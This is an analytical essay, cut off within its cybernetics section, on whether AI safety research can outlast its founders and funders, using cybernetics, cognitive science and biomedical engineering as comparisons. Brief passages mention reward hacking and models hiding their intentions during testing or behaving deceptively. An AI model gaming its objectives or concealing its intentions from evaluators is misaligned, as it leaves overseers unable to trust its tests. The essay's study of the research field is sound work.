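# Can AI Safety Outlast Its Founders and Funders? Markers of a Durable Research Field

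## What would it mean for AI safety to last as a research field?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It covers alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend), evaluation (testing what a model can do, including dangerous things) and interpretability (using a network's internal computations to explain its outputs). It also includes related work on governance (the laws, standards and company policies that limit how people build and release these systems).

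The worry that AI could threaten human survival is older than the research on it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger of machines far more intelligent than people. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the worry into five technical problems that machine-learning researchers could work on. One was reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that steers people into such careers, estimates that the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. If that is roughly right, nearly everyone in AI safety joined within the past decade, and no generation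 of its researchers has yet retired.

Four kinds of organization employ these people. Companies that build the most capable models, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, have safety researchers on staff. Nonprofits do research and train newcomers; MATS, a mentoring program for aspiring researchers, began as a part-time project of Stanford students. Universities contribute professors and doctoral students. Governments joined last, through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Philanthropic grants fund much of the nonprofit work, and 80,000 Hours names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as the largest funder.

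Because AI safety is such a young field, it is hard to judge from the inside whether the research would continue without its founders and first donors. An older field offers a comparison.

### Cybernetics

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named cybernetics in his 1948 book *Cybernetics: Or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*. The central idea of cybernetics is feedback. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a set value and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it measures next. Wiener had worked on a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War, and he came to think that animals steer themselves by the same kind of loop, so that a machine could serve as a model of an animal and vice versa.

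The cybernetics meetings began before the field had that name. The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation hosted ten conferences from 1946 to 1953, according to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Cybernetics “Thought Collective”*. They dealt with "circular causal and feedback mechanisms" in living things and societies. *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) recounts that Heinz von Foerster, who later edited the proceedings, suggested putting "cybernetics" in the title only after Wiener's book appeared.

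The conferences drew people from a wide range of fields. The neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch chaired them, and the core group listed in the American Society for Cybernetics' *Coalescence of Cybernetics* also includes the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the electrical engineer Julian Bigelow and the mathematician Walter Pitts. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, came too. Mead recalled in 1968 that for a while Wiener's ideas had seemed likely to become a general way of thinking.

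They did not, and the few American university programs in cybernetics mostly closed when their founders retired or died. Umpleby suspects that the movement never really unified, with participants staying in their home disciplines and disagreeing on fundamentals. The definitions he collects range from "a general theory of regulation" to "the art of constructing defensible metaphors". He is a former president of the American Society for Cybernetics and tells the story largely from its side.

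### What can survive, and what cannot survive alone

A field's ideas, people, organizations and name can each survive without the others. Cybernetics provides an example of each, so it would be too quick to say that it died.

The ideas of cybernetics lasted best. In *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a 2017 review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ronald Kline's history of the movement, David Auerbach finds them scattered across artificial intelligence, cognitive science, computational neuroscience, control theory and complexity theory. When the American Society for Cybernetics held no meetings in the late 1970s, researchers from von Foerster's laboratory at the University of Illinois went to those of a neighbouring society for general systems research. The *Journal of Cybernetics* also outlasted its ties to the American Society for Cybernetics, which had founded it but lost a dispute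 with the publisher in arbitration. The journal continued without the society, printing mostly engineering while cyberneticians were turning to biology and the social sciences. Part of the field's name survives in "cyberspace", a word known to millions of people who have never heard of Wiener.

Sociologists use the term institutionalization for the process by which a field gains posts, training, venues and money that no longer depend on particular people. A founder who raises the money, picks the staff and chooses the research questions has built an organization, but it is institutionalized only to the extent that someone else could take over and keep paying the staff if the founder left.

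A field is absorbed when other disciplines take up its ideas while its name and organizations fade. This is not obviously a failure. If every machine-learning department taught its students to check a model for deceptive behaviour, a person who cared only about preventing harm could reasonably be pleased, whatever the course was called. But absorption can waste effort. Umpleby observes that without educational programs people tend to reinvent the key ideas, and his example is the complexity research centred on the Santa Fe Institute, where researchers rarely refer to the earlier work. This could be a serious problem for AI safety, because its researchers may have little time to learn old lessons twice.

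### Topics, fields and disciplines

A topic, such as reward hacking, is a question that anyone can take up, even for a single paper, while a field is a community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe a field as a "recognizably cohesive community of researchers engaged in inquiry into a subject matter", and they think AI safety clearly qualifies. They use "discipline" for the same thing, but note that some readers would reserve that word for communities with a high level of institutional recognition, such as their own academic departments. The stricter usage is more helpful for questions of durability. Computer science is a discipline in this sense, with departments, degrees and hiring committees. A computer science department that loses its expert on reward hacking may well replace her with a cryptographer, but it will continue to do computer science.

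A research topic can grow while the field that first took it up produces a shrinking share of the work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 analysis of papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), checked safety papers for ties to a list of known safety organizations, training programs and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, with NeurIPS still to come, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text could be checked had one. Most of the growth came from researchers outside the dedicated organizations. The software missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, too few to change that conclusion.

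That could be very good for the field's durability, since work that never depended on the founders' money can continue without it. It could also mean that many authors write one safety paper while the subject is fashionable and then move on. We would need to know what positions the authors hold and whether they stay to tell these cases apart, because a count of papers doesn't include that information.

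### Where the boundary runs

Any count of papers, people or professors in AI safety depends on how the person counting defines the field, and published definitions differ a great deal.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) defines AI safety narrowly as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, loss of control, catastrophe and misuse, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A language model sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and 2,182 (3.1%) met this definition.

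Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a broad definition, counting research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, some twenty times Silva's number. That is about 2% of AI research, a smaller share than Silva found, because ETO searched English-language AI articles published anywhere, while Silva looked only at ten prominent conferences.

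Under ETO's rules, a paper on keeping a car's cameras accurate in falling snow is safety research because robustness to corrupted input counts, while under Silva's it belongs with reliability. ETO's definition is broader, but it doesn't cover everything in Silva's. It tends to exclude public-policy research, even when the subject is AI safety, whereas Silva's includes policy and governance.

The cleanest test of how much the definition matters is to compare the same papers under two definitions. Roytburg and Miller had earlier sorted papers from many of the same conferences, using a broad definition of safety that included robustness and verification. Silva matched 4,317 of these with papers in the new collection. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, only 27.3% were safety under the narrow definition. Another 31.0% were classified as reliability, 32.1% as general machine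 learning and the rest as ethics. Some of the gap may come from using different language models to sort the papers, but the two efforts agreed on 81% of the ethics papers, so the definition probably explains most of it.

Both efforts also left out work that had not gone through a conference. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, acknowledges that this restriction excludes a significant portion of the work, including preprints and research from companies. Some subjects are affected more than others. Silva found only two papers on control, the study of how to keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to, and interprets such gaps as a sign that the field neglects the catastrophes it warns about, but it is at least as likely that researchers publish this kind of work elsewhere.

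Researchers disagree about what should count as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, because a boundary drawn around future catastrophes leads funders and policymakers to overlook other harms without good reason. Silva criticizes the narrow boundary more sharply, pointing out that none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities in its abstract. Silva grants that some such results could follow from the definition itself, which classifies most work on social bias as ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that boundaries affect who collaborates with whom and whom the public sees as experts, and that these effects grow as journals, funders and departments form around those boundaries. Institutionalizing AI safety would therefore help settle which version of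 the field lasts.

How worried one should be also depends on how the field is defined. Under ETO's broad definition, it is already well established in academia. ETO's *AI safety* gives figures for 2019 to 2024 in which eight of the ten organizations with the most articles are universities or a national academy of sciences. Engineers will study robustness for as long as they build machines. The doubt about whether the field can outlast its founders and funders concerns the narrower work on alignment, dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and the related governance research.

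### Posts, grants and fellowships

Two researchers can sit in the same corridor, doing the same work, with very different prospects of being there in ten years.

The most secure arrangement is a permanent university post. In the United States, a new assistant professor typically serves about six years on probation before the university decides on tenure. After that, the university can dismiss her only on narrow grounds, such as serious misconduct, a financial emergency or the closure of her program, and she may stay for thirty years. An outside donor who loses interest in her subject cannot remove her. When she retires, the university may refill the post, and a post refilled this way is called a faculty line. But the department chooses the new professor's specialty, so her field keeps the post only if her colleagues want another person who works in it.

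A grant pays for a project or an organization over a set period, commonly one to five years, and the salaries stop if the funder does not renew it. Researchers call this soft money. In a small example from cybernetics, a National Science Foundation grant in the late 1970s paid the telephone charges that let cyberneticians across the United States confer by computer, years before most academics had email. The service was popular, but when the grant ended after three years, the users' universities would not pay the charges, as Umpleby recalls with some disappointment.

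Fellowships are shorter still, and they pay for a person's training or early research. A postdoctoral fellowship usually lasts two or three years, but many AI safety fellowships last only months. IAPS, a policy research group, runs a three-month fellowship for people seeking policy jobs. Fellowships are designed to end, and the host has no obligation to the fellow afterwards, so a fellowship permanently strengthens the field only if there is a job to go to next.

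A job's title or funding source can give the wrong impression of how secure it is. A "research professor" may depend entirely on grants, while a philanthropist's gift, which sounds like soft money, can endow a chair and pay its holder's salary from investment income indefinitely. Jobs in companies and government institutes fit neither pattern well. Many have no end date, but a company can close a safety team within weeks, and a government can change an institute's budget or purpose after an election.

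## Which markers show that a field can outlast its founders and funders?

Even tenured professors retire, so a field lasts only if others take over from them. Since at least the 1960s, sociologists of science have studied how new fields find successors. They mostly work from history, comparing a field that took hold with one that didn't, or the same field in different countries.

### What makes a new field stick

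Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, asked why experimental psychology became a lasting science in Germany in the late nineteenth century, when scholars in France and Britain had much the same ideas. They attributed the difference to academic jobs. German physiology had become crowded, so a young physiologist could wait many years for a chair, while philosophy had more openings but less scientific prestige. Wilhelm Wundt, a physiologist, took a chair in philosophy and applied laboratory methods to questions about the mind. He helped create a new academic role, the experimental psychologist, and students could plan a career around it.

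A study of who taught whom among the early psychologists of Germany, France, Britain and the United States found that the German pioneers had many academic descendants, including a good number of the Americans, while the French and British had few. If this is right, a field lasts where universities offer careers in it, and good ideas without such careers tend to fade with the people who had them. Historians have disputed parts of the story, and one discipline in four countries is a small sample.

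Edward Shils made a related argument about his own discipline, sociology, in 1970. He considered an intellectual activity institutionalized when the people who do it interact closely, inside organizations that schedule its teaching, judge its results, and admit, promote and pay its practitioners. Max Weber and Georg Simmel wrote some of the most admired sociology of their time, but Germany had almost no sociology posts and neither man left behind a department of successors. The University of Chicago had a department, a journal and a steady supply of doctoral students, and its approach spread across the United States. Shils predicted that, of two bodies of work of equal quality, the better organized one would have more influence. He was a Chicago professor himself, which may have biased his account, and organization can't explain the whole difference because the Nazis drove many German sociologists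 out of their jobs after 1933.

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat a new field as something like a political movement. Its members share a program for changing what their colleagues study or how they study it. The program is contentious, because success would give the members posts and attention that other people now have. Frickel and Gross expect such a movement to appear when high-status researchers are unhappy with the main tendencies of their discipline. They give three conditions that make success more likely:

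- The movement can get money, jobs, equipment and prestige.
- It has places, such as graduate programs, where members spend long periods with possible recruits.
- Its members describe their ideas in terms that matter to people already working in the discipline.

On their definition every movement is temporary. A successful one ends when its program has become ordinary academic life.

They illustrate the theory with movements that succeeded and movements that failed, which is better than studying successes alone. But Muehlhauser (2014), who was then running an early AI safety nonprofit, describes the propositions in his interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* as a starting point that no comprehensive analysis yet supports. Frickel agreed that case studies have limits and said he wanted explicit comparisons between disciplines and countries. He also wondered whether new fields arrive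 in waves. Social psychology and criminology emerged around the 1930s, and in the 1970s universities created degree programs in women's studies, African American studies and Chicano studies. If fields do arrive in waves, a field's rapid growth partly reflects when it appeared, and one should be careful about assuming that growth will continue.

In the last of these accounts, *New academic fields as admittance-seeking social movements*, Hambrick and Chen (2008) studied strategic management, which grew out of a business school course on business policy and became a recognized research field with its own journal and society. They describe a new field as seeking admittance because professors in established fields control the posts it wants. Its members have to show that existing fields neglect their questions (differentiation), organize people and resources (mobilization) and convince established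 fields that their work meets accepted standards (legitimacy building). These aims are in some tension, since a field has to be different enough to deserve its own posts but familiar enough for established professors to respect it. The propositions rest on an in-depth study of one field that succeeded, so they describe how admission can happen better than they predict which fields will gain it.

None of these scholars thinks good ideas are enough. Frickel told Muehlhauser that the ideas that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances to support them. That may be too strong for sciences where an experiment can settle a dispute quickly. It is more plausible for AI safety, where much of the concern is about systems nobody has built yet and researchers may disagree for years about what would count as evidence.

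### Six markers, and how each can mislead

A marker is a sign of institutionalization that one can count or date. Six markers are useful for AI safety, and each helps a field continue in a different way.

A faculty line gives a field a chance to replace a professor when she retires. Until then, she admits doctoral students, sits on hiring committees and votes on promotions. But tenure leaves her free to change her subject, and if she is the only specialist among forty professors, she will probably lose an argument about what her successor should work on. Four or five specialists who teach a popular course have a better chance of winning that argument.

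Doctoral programs commit a university for years, since enrolled students need supervisors until they graduate. They also force professors to agree on what a newcomer must know. But a program can consist of little more than a web page and a list of professors from other departments. It may depend on one supervisor's grants, or close after a fixed number of yearly intakes. Even a healthy program does little to help a field last if nearly all its graduates leave the subject.

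Researchers who want promotion need to publish where hiring committees will notice. A dedicated venue (a journal, conference or society whose main purpose is the field's own work) supplies referees who understand the subject. Editors usually serve limited terms, so the people who run a venue get practice at handing it over. But venues cost little to run, so they are weak evidence alone that a field will last. A dozen volunteers can run a workshop for years without any paid posts. A journal can also continue with different contents, as the *Journal of Cybernetics* did, because its publisher needs manuscripts and subscribers more than any particular subject.

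A government safety institute is a state body that tests or studies advanced AI systems for safety or security. It runs on taxes, so it can keep paying researchers after philanthropists lose interest. If a law requires the tests, the state will need people who can do them whichever party is in power. Without such a law, one minister can create an institute by announcement and the next can close it the same way. Civil servants rarely supervise doctorates, so even a secure institute depends on other organizations to train its recruits.

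Training programs prepare newcomers in weeks or months and can expand much faster than universities. How much they add to a field's durability depends on where their graduates go. If one funder paid for both a program and most of the jobs its graduates take, even an 80% placement rate in the field would be almost no evidence of what would happen without that funder.

A career ladder is a series of posts that lets a person advance from trainee to senior researcher without leaving the field. People choose a specialty partly by looking at the careers of those ten years ahead of them. A field with many entry-level fellowships but few senior posts will lose people in their thirties, about when they have become good at training others. A career ladder can also look complete even when temporary grants fund every post or all the posts are at one company.

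### Four questions to ask of any marker

All six markers can exist without making the field more durable, so the four questions below supplement a simple count. They synthesize the sociological work, but no one has tested whether they predict which fields last.

1. Has it survived a change of leader? Founder dependence is the degree to which an organization would close or change its purpose if its founder left. The best evidence is that a founder has already left and the work went on. A succession plan is weaker evidence. A young organization may have neither, in which case the honest answer is that we don't know.
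2. Who would pay if the main funder left? A useful answer names a payer and gives that payer's reason. Universities pay professors because students need teaching, and companies pay for research that helps them sell products. The risk grows with funder concentration, the share of a field's money that comes from its largest one or few sources. Five small foundations that all follow the largest one's advice offer less protection than their number suggests.
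3. Does it produce people who train others? A summer school may teach a thousand students, and if none of them ever supervises anyone, the field will need a new source of teachers when the present ones retire.
4. How long is it committed for? This should be a number of years, or a date. A three-year grant with one year left counts as one year, however confident its holder is of renewal.

The same marker can be strong on one question and weak on another. An endowed chair can have secure funding for a century even if its holder never has a student. A fellowship program might train excellent supervisors but have money for only the next eighteen months. Adding the answers up into a score would be a mistake, because a long funding commitment doesn't compensate for having no successors.

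It also matters which markers occur together. A doctoral program and faculty positions are better evidence of durability when they are in the same subject, so that the program's graduates can apply for the positions. Frickel and Gross list jobs and recruiting sites as separate conditions, but the two support each other, because a recruit who sees no job at the end has a good reason to choose another field.

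### An invented field with 100 posts

In a hypothetical field with 100 research posts, one large funder pays for 60, fixed-term grants from other sources pay for 30, and the remaining 10 are permanent university posts that departments refill.

Suppose a field has 100 posts, and one large funder pays for 60 of them. If that funder leaves and nobody replaces its money, 40 posts remain. If the other grants then expire without renewal, 10 remain. Counting posts before the funder left would not distinguish this field from one with 100 permanent posts.

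This is close to a worst case. Other funders might take over 20 of the 60 lost posts, leaving the field with 60 posts instead of 40. But the 30 grant-funded posts may be less independent than they look. If their funders gave money partly because they trusted the large funder's judgment, some of those funders could leave at the same time. In the example, anywhere from 10 to 100 posts could remain. In a real field, the number would depend on the other payers' reasons for staying.

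Even the 10 permanent posts last only if there are people to fill them. Self-replacement is a field's capacity to train people who obtain posts in it and train others in turn. One can estimate it for permanent posts by multiplying two numbers:

self-replacement ratio = doctorates trained per permanent post × share of those doctorates who obtain such a post

Suppose each professor trains five doctoral students over her career and one in five of them gets a permanent post in the field. The ratio of successors to professors is then 5 × 1/5 = 1, so ten professors train 50 students, 10 of whom replace them, and the field keeps its size. If only one in ten gets such a post, the ratio is 0.5, and the ten professors have five successors, who in turn have two or three.

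Training more people raises a low ratio only if there are posts for them to fill. If a field refills ten posts and adds no new ones, ten people per generation can get permanent jobs, whether it trains 50 doctoral students or 500. Training 500 instead of 50 would cut each graduate's chance from one in five to one in fifty and leave the ratio at 1. But graduates sometimes win posts that departments advertised for a broader subject, such as machine learning, and keep working in their specialty. More and stronger candidates could then increase the number of posts in the field. How often this happens is probably one of the most important facts about a young field, and a count of its doctoral students doesn't measure it.

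The ratio leaves out the 40 doctoral graduates who don't become professors. Some will do research in companies or government, and a few of those will train junior colleagues. So a field with a ratio below 1 may still survive, but its future depends on employers who have made no long-term commitment to it.

### When a funder leaves on purpose

Biomedical engineering kept its place in universities after losing a major private funder. The Whitaker Foundation, which began in the mid-1970s with money from the industrialist Uncas Whitaker, came to concentrate on the field. Its governing committee decided to spend everything instead of preserving an endowment, and the foundation closed in 2006 after giving away hundreds of millions of dollars.

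The foundation spent much of its money on things that would remain after it closed. It helped universities start departments, hire professors and construct buildings, and the universities took on the continuing costs. By the time it closed, others had their own reasons to support the field. Students paid tuition because they wanted the degree, medical-device companies hired graduates, and the US National Institutes of Health had gained an institute for biomedical imaging and bioengineering in 2000.

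In the invented field, this would be like the large funder persuading universities to make 20 of the 60 posts it funds permanent before it left. The field would then have 60 posts left, and 30 after the other grants expired, rather than 10.

It is hard to know how much credit the foundation deserves, because demand for medical technology was growing anyway and universities might have created many of these departments without help, though perhaps later. A funder who copies this approach can pay a professor for her first five years, but the university has to want to keep her for the next twenty-five. In biomedical engineering, students and federal grants made that attractive.

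### What happened to cognitive science?

Cognitive science began in the 1970s as an attempt to build a single science of the mind from psychology, linguistics, philosophy, artificial intelligence, neuroscience and anthropology. It has a journal, an annual conference and, since 1979, a society. In *What happened to cognitive science?*, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) tested whether it had become the unified field its founders wanted, looking at teaching and hiring as well as publications.

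They used four indicators, two about publications and two about universities. Rigoli, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Where is Cognitive Science Now?*, a symposium paper by two of the original researchers and three people who had written replies, summarize the results:

| Indicator | What Núñez and colleagues examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Articles in the journal *Cognitive Science*, 2000 to 2018 | Cognitive psychology increasingly dominated the journal's surroundings |
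| Author affiliations | Contributors to the same journal | Most came from psychology programs |
| Professors' training | The four departments of cognitive science that granted doctorates | Psychology had more than its share |
| Undergraduate courses | All 33 North American institutions that offered a bachelor's degree in the field in 2018 | No course was compulsory at all of them |

Anthropology had almost disappeared from cognitive science. None of the 33 bachelor's programs clearly required a course in anthropology, and none of the professors in the four doctoral departments had a background in it. Núñez and colleagues concluded that cognitive science had "failed to transition to a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field", and asked what an employer should expect a cognitive science graduate to know.

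The journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* printed eleven commentaries. In the bluntest, *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?'*, McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) objected that the criteria "fail to reflect the true nature of the field", which they considered thriving in research and education. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, agreed that psychology had become too dominant, but denied that the field was ever meant to have one unified theory. If she is right, Núñez and colleagues measured the field against a goal that many of its members never had.

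Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, made a more limited criticism. She accepted most of the data and found the two university indicators especially worrying, because a field's future depends so much on training. But she called the publication indicators coarse proxies. An author's department is an imperfect guide to her background, and anthropologists who study cognition often work outside anthropology departments. They also publish in books and in other disciplines' journals, which a count of journal citations will miss. She gave the example of a *Cognitive Science* article about how people in rural Madagascar understand death. More than half of its 51 references were anthropological, but only two of those had appeared in anthropology journals.

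Bender also looked at the society's other journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, where editors invite collections of articles on a theme. Of 42 collections published between 2009 and 2018, 13 included some anthropology, as did about 12% of the individual contributions, so the choice of journal affects the result. These figures are weaker evidence about the field's direction, because the journal's editors deliberately look for work outside the mainstream. Bender also acknowledges that her corrections don't remove the overall imbalance.

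A later study supports the finding about psychology. *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science* (Abburu and Mukherjee, 2024) examined articles from 2012 to 2022 and found that 57% of first authors in two leading cognitive science journals came from psychology departments. The figure was 59% in *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal, and 50% at the society's conference.

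Forty years after its society began, cognitive science still had journals, a conference, four doctoral departments and 33 bachelor's programs. A field can evidently last for decades without agreeing on a theory or a curriculum. However, cognitive science doesn't control most of the jobs its authors hold, because psychology departments pay those authors and will choose their successors. This makes the authors' jobs secure, but if psychologists lost interest in the subject, cognitive science could lose more than half the contributors to its main journals without any program closing.

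The lack of a common curriculum may matter for a similar reason. Without an agreed core, a dean can replace one course with another and nobody can easily say what is missing, whereas a university that drops a core taught in every other department offers a visibly incomplete degree. This is a conjecture that the four indicators don't test, since they describe the field's composition and give little information about which programs are at risk of closing.

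### If other disciplines take over the ideas

*Missing the Forest for the Trees*, another of the 2019 commentaries, grants that cognitive science didn't follow the path its founders expected, but maintains that it is alive and well. One could go further and doubt whether counting departments and journals is a good way to judge a field at all, since the best thing that can happen to an idea might be for other fields to absorb it.

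Cognitive science gives this objection a good deal of support. Behaviourism, which explained people and animals by their observable responses, dominated American psychology in the mid-twentieth century. Abburu and Mukherjee describe a citation analysis by Engelen, who found that the cognitive approach had largely displaced behaviourism within psychology by the late 1970s. They also report that Cooper, one of the 2019 commentators, suggested that cognitive psychology is turning into cognitive science. So the many psychologists who publish in the field's journals may do so partly because its ideas persuaded them. A count of cognitive science departments alone would include only four and omit the much larger number of psychology departments that the same ideas had changed.

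The markers measure whether organizations survive, not whether their work is good. The writer Arthur Koestler left money for a chair of parapsychology, the study of telepathy and similar claims, at the University of Edinburgh. The chair has outlived both Koestler and its first holder, who trained many doctoral students. It does better on the four questions than most AI safety organizations are likely to, but few scientists would consider that evidence for telepathy.

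But absorption into other disciplines suits finished results better than unsolved problems. A textbook can preserve a finished result, and an engineer can use the mathematics of feedback without knowing that cybernetics existed. Alignment is still unsolved, so it needs people whose job is to keep working on it, and other disciplines have no finished method to adopt.

Other disciplines also tend to take what helps with their own questions. Machine-learning engineers have an everyday use for interpretability tools, which can help them see why a model makes mistakes. They have less reason to spend years studying whether a future model could hide its intentions during testing, unless a regulator or customer requires it or a frightening accident forces them to. The tools could be widely adopted while the question that led researchers to build some of them became a minority interest again.

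Absorption is also hard to observe. Bender points out that when a new field adopts an idea thoroughly, later researchers forget which discipline it came from. Citations to the founders might fall because their ideas have become common knowledge, or because researchers have lost interest in them.

Jobs and teaching are more informative markers than the number of papers. If machine-learning departments taught students to test models for deception and hired professors to improve the tests, most of the worry about founders and funders would go away. But the number of papers using the tests might keep rising for years after the last specialist in deception had left, if departments adopted only the tests themselves.

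## How institutionalized was cybernetics at its peak?

Cybernetics peaked at different times on different measures. It was most famous around 1950. American researchers built their main cybernetics organizations from the late 1950s through the 1960s, and the Soviet Union roughly doubled its number of cybernetics institutes in 1965. University teaching in the United States and Britain seems to have peaked in the 1970s. Cybernetics never seems to have had more than a few university departments in the West, and the Soviet program was smaller than officially reported.

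### Fame came before organizations

By the end of 1949, Wiener's *Cybernetics* had sold over 22,000 copies, surprisingly many for such a mathematical book. Stephan's *The Cybernetics Moment, Or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, a review of Kline's history, places Wiener near the peak of the "cybernetics moment" that year. By the early 1950s, people hoped cybernetics would solve problems in everything from machinery to city planning. Kline attributes some of the sales to people who never read the book, so the sales figures are better evidence of curiosity than of a research community.

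The peak of American research is harder to date. Stephan concludes from Kline's evidence that funders in the 1950s greatly favoured grant proposals that mentioned cybernetics. In *Whither Cybernetics*, Anderton (1980) likewise describes the decade after 1948 as one of rapid development and the next as one of reaction, when critics accused the field of reducing living things to machines. But some of the main American organizations came later. Von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory opened at the University of Illinois in 1958, and the American Society for Cybernetics dates from 1964. Stephan notes that by then many people thought the word had been overused. The 1960s are the better choice for the peak if we measure research by its organizations.

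A delay like this isn't surprising, because a field can become famous within a week of a magazine article, while a university may need years to approve a degree and hire people to teach it.

The Soviet timetable differed because the government set it. According to the British cybernetician Stafford Beer, Soviet officials treated cybernetics as an "imperialist device" until the mid-1950s (reprinted in Müller, *Zur Geschichte der Kybernetik*, 2008). In 1961 a Communist Party congress decided to make cybernetics an instrument of national management policy, and by the middle of the decade new institutes, journals and conferences were quickly appearing. The fullest count of them is in the CIA's *Major Developments in the SovBloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966), a secret report that the agency released in 2018.

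No single year would give a fair count for every country. In 1965, the Soviet institutes were multiplying, but two of the best-known Western programs, at Brunel University in London and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), did not exist yet.

### American laboratories and two small degrees

Müller names MIT, the University of Chicago and von Foerster's laboratory in Illinois as centres of cybernetic research in the United States. At MIT, Wiener and McCulloch each ran a laboratory, but they had largely stopped working together. A laboratory is weaker evidence of institutionalization than a department, because it often depends on one scientist's grants and rarely offers its own degree.

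At least two American universities offered degrees in cybernetics. UCLA's was an undergraduate major that began in 1972, according to *Cybernetics combines many disciplines* (Chou, 2004). Professors from several departments taught it, so it needed no posts in cybernetics. It was also very small. The student newspaper reported 14 declared students (Daily Bruin, 1997) and, a year later, an enrolment of 35 (Daily Bruin, 1998). The second article called it the only undergraduate cybernetics program in the country. The two figures may not be comparable, but a university could close a major of either size without much protest.

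UCLA kept its cybernetics major but renamed it Computational and Systems Biology in the fall of 2006, and it still led to a Bachelor of Science eleven years later, according to UCLA's *2017 Academic Program* (2017). Someone who counted only programs called "cybernetics" would record a closure in 2006, although students could still study much the same thing. The old name had become awkward, and Chou describes a student who had to explain the word at his medical school interviews.

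San Jose State University, also in California, had a master's program in Cybernetic Systems that most likely began in the late 1960s. *The Early Years*, the university's timeline of its engineering college, lists the program under 1953. That is probably too early, because the same entry includes a scholar-in-residence program from Norman Gunderson's time as dean, from 1955 to 1970. A university biography, *Gunderson, Norman O. (1918-1996)* (1996), credits him with starting both programs during those years. He directed the master's program in 1970, and most of the papers in the Online Archive of California's *Norman Gunderson Cybernetic Systems Program Collection, 1952-2004 (bulk 1967-1984)* date from 1967 onwards.

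The program was still giving out an award in Gunderson's name in 1986, but it is unclear when the program closed. One of its teachers, the cybernetician Bill Reckmeyer, had a secure career, though not in cybernetics alone. He worked at San Jose State University from 1977 to 2017 and taught for the Cybernetic Systems program, the anthropology department and 13 other departments, according to the university's staff profile, *Bill Reckmeyer*.

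There were probably a few more American programs. But in *Cybernetics and Systems Science in Academics* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 1992), Joslyn and Heylighen complained that very few existed anywhere and that cyberneticians had failed to find academic homes or create their own. They wrote well after the peak and wanted more programs, but as promoters of the field they were well placed to know of any.

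### Two British departments

Britain had about a quarter of America's population and at least two full departments of cybernetics.

The University of Reading had a cybernetics department by 1967. James Lovelock, who proposed that the Earth regulates itself as a living organism does, became a visiting professor there that year, according to the university's *EC3 James Lovelock and Cybernetics at Reading* (2023). The university still admitted students to a bachelor's degree in cybernetics in 2014, and its course description, *BSc Cybernetics* (2016), refers to Wiener's definition of the subject.

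Cybernetics lasted at Reading for at least 49 years. In 2015 a review found that most courses in the school that taught the cybernetics degree had too few students to be viable. The school had also lost £1.94 million in a year and done poorly in a national assessment of research. The university's announcement, *University Executive Board recommends major reorganisation of Systems Engineering* (2015), recommended admitting no new cybernetics students from 2016 and keeping computer science, which had nearly 60% of the school's undergraduates. The school closed on 31 July 2016 (*School of Systems Engineering to close on 31 July 2016*, 2016), and the university let existing students finish their degrees.

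Brunel's program began with outside money. According to *Frank George* (Elstob, 1998), a former lecturer's tribute to the head of the department, Beer promoted the idea of an institute while working for the International Publishing Corporation, which helped pay for it. Tony Benn, the Minister of Technology, backed the plan in 1968. George held a full-time chair, and Gordon Pask, who built teaching machines, held a part-time one. Within a few years the institute had become a university department that taught only postgraduates.

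The Brunel department had a real curriculum. The Cybernetics Society's *Syllabus of taught course for research students* (2003) lists 15 subjects, including logic, information theory, artificial intelligence, human psychology and management. Few specialists could have taught more than a handful of these, and the department was small. In the early 1980s, when the government cut university budgets, administrators considered departments with fewer than about 15 academics uneconomical. Brunel made cybernetics a division of its electrical engineering department, and George, who was over 60, left to write and to edit journals.

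Reading, Brunel, UCLA and San Jose State therefore all seem to have had cybernetics programs from about 1972 until the early 1980s. This makes the 1970s the best candidate for the peak of teaching, although the opening or closing dates of programs elsewhere could change that. Yet Müller writes that by the mid-1970s research money was lacking and cyberneticians were weighing whether to narrow the field or broaden it.

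### The rest of Western Europe, journals and societies

The evidence for university posts elsewhere in Western Europe is thin. Müller gives no total, but concludes that departments and institutes appeared in some places and that cybernetics never became established everywhere as a discipline. He attributes this to its being designed from the start to cut across disciplines, and observes that most people who consider themselves cyberneticians work in departments of other subjects. The Daily Bruin, a student newspaper, said in passing in 1998 that the curriculum was "more developed in Europe", but that remark can't replace a count.

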